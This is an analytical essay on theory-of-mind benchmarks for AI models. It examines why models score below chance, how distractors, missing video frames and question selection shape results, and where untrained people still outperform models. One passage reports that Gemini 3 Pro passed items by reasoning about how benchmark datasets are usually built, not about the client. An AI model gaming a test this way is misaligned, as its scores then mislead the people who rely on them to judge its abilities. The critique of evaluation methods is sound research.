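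The writing style may also have helped the counsellor. The real continuation in the alcohol example includes "I guess, I mean, since it's just there" and a client who breaks off after "So", while the clients in GPT-4o's versions finish their sentences. A practising counsellor could probably tell which of the four exchanges really happened without reading the profile. Hiding the profile and asking counsellors to pick the real exchange would test this. If they still got most of them right, the expert ceiling would be weak evidence of how well counsellors forecast from mental states.

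### Worse than guessing

GPT-4.1 got 8 of the 136 counselling items right, or 6%. Someone picking at random would get about 34 right, or 25%. A score that far below chance can't come from ignorance alone, so something must have led GPT-4.1 to favour the wrong options. A person who guessed at random among the three options GPT-4.1 didn't choose would score about 31%.

The distractors are the most likely cause of the below-chance scores, so those scores partly reflect how the answer options were written. GPT-4o wrote both the profiles and the distractors, and the distractors often repeat a profile's themes more closely than the real conversation does. In a persuasion example, the profile describes someone who finds donating meaningful and feels positive about the charity. In one distractor, the speakers say that even small amounts can create real change. In the real exchange, the donor remembers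 a children's group at church that collected coins for the charity. The profile doesn't mention a church, so a model that picks the option closest to the profile will choose the distractor.

To test the effect of the distractors, Yadav and colleagues replaced them with the openings of other, randomly chosen conversations. They report gains of 44 to 83 points across all 13 models they retested, though subtracting the published scores gives a range of 40 to 85. GPT-5 rose from 15% to 95% on counselling. The gains were smallest on persuasion, perhaps because the replacements there were often about the same charity.

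The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on shortcuts such as matching topics, and can't reason from mental states once the shortcuts are gone. The easier version certainly allows topic matching. If the profile mentions alcohol and three of the options are about a divorce, asthma and exam nerves, a model can pick the right answer by topic alone. But the result is equally compatible with a flaw in the harder version. If two or three options fit the profile equally well, even perfect reasoning about the client can't identify the one that really happened.

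Another of their experiments suggests that the models do use the profile. The researchers replaced each profile with one that contradicted the conversation and added "none of the above" as an option, which was now correct. Mistral Small 3.2, among the worst at forecasting, chose it 97% to 99% of the time. In a follow-up with the true profiles, it chose "none of the above" at most 1% of the time. So it could tell whether a profile fitted any of the options. But the false profiles were blatant, so the model may still be unable to make finer distinctions.

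### Should the dialogue be hidden?

Yadav and colleagues hide the dialogue because a model that can see it can often pick the right continuation by matching words and topics, without using what the client thinks. A model given only the profile should have to use it to succeed. This makes the task a stricter test than SimpleToM, in which models that correctly identified what Mary believed often failed to predict her behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) also examines this gap.

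One objection is that people don't predict each other from a profile alone. A counsellor predicting what a client will say next has just heard the client's last sentence. Knowing that the client feels torn helps mainly when combined with the question the counsellor has just asked. The profile may also leave out the detail that determines the next line, such as a childhood memory of collecting coins. Yu and colleagues let three students read the dialogue so far and asked which strategy the persuader would use next. The students got 87% right, so people without training in psychology can predict at least some conversations when they have the context.

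Hiding the dialogue doesn't prevent word matching either, because a model can still match words in the profile to words in the options. Gemini 3 Pro did this in a published extract of its reasoning, where it wrote that a client's reply "directly echoes" the stated belief. It also reasoned that the profile usually describes the correct segment in datasets of this kind. This is a sensible way to pass a test, but it involves reasoning about how researchers build benchmarks rather than about the client.

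The researchers also tested three models on 100 items with the dialogue restored, either as a short summary or in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 28% with the profile alone to 43% with the summary and 65% with the full text. With the full text, GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral Small 3.2 only 16%, so the missing dialogue can't be the main problem for these two. The distractors could still be, since GPT-4o wrote them with access to the dialogue and they fit it well.

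This experiment shows that the dialogue makes a large difference to the performance of at least one capable model, though it doesn't settle whether the task is fair. A benchmark meant to predict how useful a model would be to a counsellor should include the dialogue. The version without dialogue is better suited to testing the narrower question of whether a model can work from a written description of someone's mental state, and for that it needs distractors that clearly don't fit.

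### The model that didn't fail

Gemini 3 Pro answered 83% of the counselling items correctly, 80% of the emotional support items and 87% of the persuasion items. The expert co-author's score of 80% is in the same range, and the counsellor's perfect score is only just high enough to suggest a real advantage over the model. The experts scored far higher than most of the models, but this gap does not hold between people and AI in general. The widest gap on this task is between Gemini 3 Pro and the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored between 20% and 38%.

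It isn't clear why one model did so much better. Yadav and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate 50 pairs of reasoning traces without telling it which came from Gemini 3 Pro and which from GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.0 out of 8 and GPT-5 3.9. Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to check its choice against the whole profile before answering, while five of the GPT-5 traces ignored the profile and were about unrelated matters.

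On one item about drinking and friends, GPT-5 chose an exchange about peer pressure because it matched the client's wish to fit in. Gemini 3 Pro also considered such an exchange, but wrote that the client's reply "feels generic". This may show closer attention to the client, or it may mean that Gemini 3 Pro detected which exchange sounded like AI writing, the same cue that might have helped the counsellor.

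Memorisation is another possibility, because the original transcripts are public. When the researchers substituted false profiles, Gemini 3 Pro chose "none of the above" between 80% and 95% of the time, so it wasn't simply picking the transcript it recognised. But memory may still have helped on the ordinary items, because a model could recognise a transcript and still reject it when the profile plainly contradicts it.

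Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so nobody can rerun the test on it through Google's service. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was tested only on the checks with "none of the above". It spotted false profiles 93% to 99% of the time and wrongly rejected true ones at most 4% of the time. These figures suggest that it can also use a profile, but they don't measure forecasting. The other models in the study are even older, so their below-chance scores are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

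Other tests of acting on mental states have given very different results, even for the same model. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models make a character believe something by moving objects and directing people, rather than by persuading the character in conversation. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 scored 15% to 17% on DialToM because it is generally unable to use what it knows about other minds.

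*EnactToM* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its tasks require several agents to coordinate, so each has to decide whom to inform and when. On the hard tasks, a Gemini Pro model answered 63% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 7% of the tasks. Poor planning or communication could have caused some of these failures, just as the distractors probably caused some of the failures on DialToM.

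## Where people without training still do better than models

Untrained people do much better than models on several social tests. In one from October 2026, people scored almost twice as high as the best model. On DialToM's inference task, however, untrained people scored so far below the models that the result is hard to believe.

A lead like that could mean that people understand one another better than models do. But a model could also lose because it processes images poorly, its input has no sound or too few frames, it answers the same question inconsistently, or it fails to keep track of several people as a story goes on. The researchers might also have chosen questions that models get wrong.

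### Four tests with an untrained baseline

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated household scenes in which two people look for beer, move books and sometimes mislead each other. It splits each event between video and text, so answering requires both. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, which has no video. It contains 1,100 stories, each with five connected scenes of dialogue, and questions about how a character's beliefs, feelings and intentions change between scenes.

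*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (HSS; Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes 522 tasks, based on photographs and silent clips, that test what people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. Of these, 110 are social, with 51 about what someone believes, wants or feels and 59 about roles, norms and power. One clip shows a person who stops running after a bus, and the task is to explain why.

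The fourth test, *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses short dramas and clips from films and television. Its questions are about what the characters feel, including what one character thinks another is feeling.

| Test | Input for models | Untrained people | Best model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuMA-ToM | Simulated video and text | 93.5% (18 people) | 56.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| DynToM | Text | 77.7% (10 people) | 64.0% (GPT-4o) |
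| HSS, social tasks | Photographs and silent video | 89.1% (20 people) | 46.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AffToM | 64 still frames and subtitles | 88.8% (5 people) | 68.2% (GPT-5.5) |

The participants were online workers, graduate students and data annotators. HSS and AffToM collected only one human answer per question, so their human scores are imprecise, but this imprecision is far too small to explain the gaps between people and models.

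The models tested on MuMA-ToM and DynToM date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. *Who Knows What* (October 2026) still used MuMA-ToM as one of three tests of theory of mind. The other two studies in which untrained people outscored models are more recent, but neither included GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 models.

### Knowing what happened isn't enough

Errors in recognizing what characters do seem to explain little of people's lead over GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 50.6% from the video and 53.2% when they gave it the correct actions. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. The correct actions closed about 6% of the model's gap with people, and a gain this small could be chance.

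GPT-4o and the other models had the most trouble with motives. In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it's on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Models had to work out where Mary was least likely to think the beer was, assuming she wanted to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table, because she must have expected him to find nothing there. Most models could answer questions like this when told to assume that Mary was helping, but not when told to assume that she was hindering. They also confused deliberate hindering with failed attempts to help.

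The questions are rather like logic puzzles, so some of the models' errors may come from the wording. Even so, people answered 98.9% of the belief questions correctly, and one open-weight model, Llava 1.6 34B, answered 93.6% correctly. The same model scored 27.5%, below chance, on questions about what one character thinks another wants.

GPT-4o did much better as part of a method called LIMP, which Shi and colleagues designed. LIMP doesn't ask GPT-4o to name the motive. It takes each possible motive in turn and has GPT-4o estimate how likely a person with that motive would be to do and say what the character did. Bayes' rule then combines the estimates (∝ means "is proportional to"):

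P(motive | behaviour) ∝ P(motive) × P(step 1 | motive) × P(step 2 | motive, step 1) × ...

Suppose Sarah puts the milk in the fridge, Kevin asks where it is, and she says it is in the fridge. GPT-4o might give that reply a probability of 0.35 if Sarah wants to help, 0.10 if she is indifferent and 0.05 if she wants to hinder him. If the three motives were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants to help is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 70%.

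LIMP scored 76.6% with this step and 55.3% without it. It even beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o was given the correct actions, although LIMP's own record of the actions, extracted from the video and text, was only about 87% accurate. GPT-4o could evidently judge how a saboteur would behave but often failed to recognise one. The SimpleToM models had a similar problem. They correctly answered that Mary hadn't seen the mould but didn't use that to predict what she would do.

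### Trouble seeing

Visual perception probably matters more on the newer video tests. The clearest evidence that models see poorly comes from a general test that doesn't measure mental-state inference. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions closest to a social test are 12 about implied meaning.

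Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic.

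Guo and colleagues sorted the models' failures on HSS by cause. On the theory-of-mind tasks, models misidentified an object, a person or someone's role in 22% of failures and misread an intention in 23%. In the largest group, 39%, they failed to use a decisive cue. These failures are hard to classify as problems of either seeing or understanding. For example, a model that doesn't use a woman's glance at the door may not have detected it, or may have detected it but not recognised its relevance.

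Guo and colleagues let some models work in many steps and use tools, for example to zoom in on part of an image. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 22 points on the social tasks this way, though it also did far more thinking, which could have produced some of the gain. Extra thinking alone didn't help a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 27% on the theory-of-mind tasks at both medium and very high effort. So the models probably struggled partly because they hadn't looked carefully enough. Even with tools, the best model reached only 59.3% on the 388 HSS tasks in this experiment, most of which weren't social.

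### Silent clips and missing frames

Sound can't explain people's lead over models on HSS, because Guo and colleagues removed the audio from every clip. It explains part of their lead on AffToM, where GPT-5.5 scored 63.6% from still frames alone and 68.2% with subtitles, which narrowed its gap with people from 25 points to 21. Full audio might narrow the gap further, because subtitles don't convey a trembling voice or a sarcastic tone, which the students presumably heard.

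Models are also at a disadvantage because they see only a sample of each video's frames. AffToM's videos average about six minutes, so 64 frames means roughly one every six seconds. A wince or a quick look at someone else can easily fall between two frames. On the HSS videos, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when Guo and colleagues raised the maximum number of frames from 10 to 500.

Their main experiment used the higher limit, with two frames per second for most clips, so sparse frames can't be the main reason for people's lead in it. Google's models also received the original video files, and the best of them scored only 40.0% on the social tasks. But the viewing-condition experiments with still pictures showed that a score can depend heavily on details like these.

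Researchers can measure what each part of the input contributes by removing it. *SocialReasonBench* (2026), which has 532 questions about video-game clips, includes a muted copy of every clip for this purpose. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this more extensively in *PsycheMME*, which has 1,000 questions about social videos. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

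| Input | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Question and any answer options only | 64.0% |
| With a transcript of the speech | 67.0% |
| With the pictures | 73.4% |
| With everything | 76.5% |

The model got most of its score without any video, so the questions and answer options must hint at many of the correct answers. The best model on this test, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.7%, but it may also have relied on those hints. HSS guards against this better because test-takers write their own answers. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and clips from HSS, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6%.

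### Who knows what, and when

In DynToM, people and models read the same text, so sight and sound play no part in the comparison. People still did much better than models on one type of question.

| | People, one scene | GPT-4o, one scene | People, change | GPT-4o, change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | 83.8% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 44.5% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 91.7% | 78.7% | 45.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 51.9% |
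| Action | 76.7% | 95.1% | 76.3% | 55.6% |

GPT-4o matched or beat the students on most questions about a single scene. It did much worse on questions about whether, how and why something had changed between scenes, while the students' scores barely fell. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered its overall score from 64.0% to 61.1%. Models often used the extra steps to analyse each scene at length without comparing the scenes.

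Story length explains little of GPT-4o's deficit of about 27 points on questions about change. Language models tend to lose information from the middle of any long passage, so Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of length by extending some stories to seven scenes. Cutting these stories off after the fourth scene raised GPT-4o's accuracy on changes between the third and fourth scenes from 26% to 47%. In the standard five-scene stories, the same cut raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

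The answer key may explain more, because GPT-4-Turbo planned each character's mental states before it wrote the dialogue, and the correct answer is whatever the plan contains. In one example, a woman's emotion changes from "concerned" to "growing concern and worried". A reader who answered that her emotion hadn't changed would be marked wrong, though that answer isn't unreasonable. The students' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. If their scores followed a bell curve, about one student in seven would score below GPT-4o.

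AffToM provides stronger evidence that models have trouble understanding people. In one of its stories, a wife sees a forged medical report and believes that her husband is infertile. He infers that she feels wronged. When he later sees her discover the real report, he infers that she feels disbelief and guilt. To answer a question about the earlier moment, a model has to ignore the real report, even though it has already seen that part of the video.

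Models often failed to do this. Hu and colleagues examined the mistakes that two Qwen models made on such questions. The most common was using information that comes out later, and another was confusing what is true with what a character believes. With subtitles, GPT-5.5 scored 76% on questions about one person's state of mind and 57% on questions about what people think others feel. The students' scores fell less, from 92% to 85%.

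Hu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on similar questions, rewarding it partly for reasoning from the right character's point of view. Its score on the questions about what people think others feel rose from 37% to 51%, almost matching GPT-5.5's score without subtitles. It also gained 5 to 7 points on four other sets of social questions, so it had probably learned more than the format of AffToM.

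In these four tests, models only watch or read. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) instead tested 13 models in live scenes, where two simulated characters cooperate or compete using speech, movement, gaze and facial expressions. Most of the models couldn't produce coherent nonverbal signals. Even when one character did signal something, the other failed to interpret it and respond. But Yan and colleagues judged the models by the outcome each scene should have had, so the results don't show that the models do worse than people. Rankings from live tests can also be unstable. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena where models play games of deception and hidden information, the reliability of the rankings depended strongly on the game.

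### Right once, wrong the next time

A person who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in a similar one. To test whether models are as dependable, Kelly and colleagues grouped their 544 questions into sets of four close variants and asked every model each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

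This test gives no evidence that people are more consistent than the best models, and the top five models did better than people on single answers. Four people answered one question from each set of four variants, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time. Getting a whole set right requires getting that question right, so their score for complete sets could be at most 90.8%. If a person's mistakes on the four variants were unrelated, it would be about 68% (0.908⁴).

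About half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so inconsistency doesn't explain all of it.

Inconsistency can be much worse on social tasks. On the standard coordination tasks in *EnactToM*, a Gemini Pro model succeeded at least once in three tries on 62.5% of tasks, but all three times on only 12.5%. Poor planning could again be the cause, so this doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.

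Different models make many of the same mistakes on social tests, which suggests that these mistakes aren't random. PsycheMME includes questions about when to step into a conversation and when to hold back. On 21 of them, at least five of the eight leading commercial models chose the same wrong option. Taking the majority answer from several models gave a lower score (58%) than using the best model alone (67%).

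### Questions chosen because models fail them

Suppose a person and a model each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. To make the test harder, a researcher keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong. The model's score on those is 0%, and the person's should be about 90%, although they did equally well on the full set. If the researcher then drops the questions the person missed, the person's lead grows to 100 points.

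Kelly and colleagues used a milder version of both steps. They kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models got it wrong in four tries. They later dropped every set in which fewer than three of four people had solved the original question. This filter and a quality check raised the human score from 80.3% to 90.8%. The top five models still scored 96% to 98%, so the questions that earlier models got wrong between May and July were mostly easy for the leading models by November.

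HSS's reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks and required unanimous agreement on the answer. This requirement favours people because it removes the tasks on which they disagree. But the review procedure has no step that selects questions models fail, so such selection can't easily explain people's 43-point lead on social tasks. Guo and colleagues treat the theory-of-mind scores as a measure of agreement with the annotators' judgement, not of the truth about the people on screen.

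Choosing questions that a model fails is sometimes justified. AffToM excludes questions whose answers a language model could guess without the video, since those can't test whether anyone has understood the video.

SimpleBench shows that a human lead can end. Its website introduced it as a text test on which people with a high-school education outperform the best models. Only some of its more than 200 multiple-choice questions test social intelligence; the rest cover space and time or trick wording. The human baseline, from nine people, is 83.7%. The site has since crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its heading and the claim that people outperform every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

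Even before the site dropped its claim that people lead, the evidence for it had become very weak. If the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of 3.3 points, almost twice their 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable. Another nine people could easily have averaged below the model.

### Giving the model a written account

Only one of the five explanations is mainly about understanding people, as the table shows. Each needs a different control.

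| Possible reason for a human lead | What it concerns | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model sees poorly | Vision | Replace the clip with a correct written account |
| It gets no sound or too few frames | Input format | Give people and models the same sound and frames |
| It loses track of who knows what | Understanding people, or handling long texts | Shorten the story, and ask what each character has seen |
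| Its answers vary between tries | Consistency | Repeat and reword the questions, for people too |
| Researchers chose questions it fails | Test design | Write new questions without trying them on models first |

The written account is the most useful of these controls because it separates errors in perceiving the video from errors in interpreting what happens. It should state who is present, what they do and say, and which way they are facing, without naming any feelings or motives. "She looks at the door twice while he is talking" is suitable, but "she looks anxiously at the door" reveals part of the answer. If a model does as well as people when given the account, its difficulty was in processing the video. If it still does worse, as GPT-4o did on MuMA-ToM, better video perception alone wouldn't have been enough to match people.

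People should take the written version as well, because they might also do worse without the faces and voices.

The person who writes the account can also make the task easier for the model by choosing which details to mention. On video, the two looks at the door are mixed in with dozens of other movements, so a writer who mentions only those looks has already picked out the decisive cue. Including ordinary movements, such as a scratch or a sip of coffee, would make the written version a fairer substitute for the video and show whether the model reads too much into them. The 110 social tasks in HSS would be good for trying this with current models, because their clips are silent and there is no tone of voice to describe.
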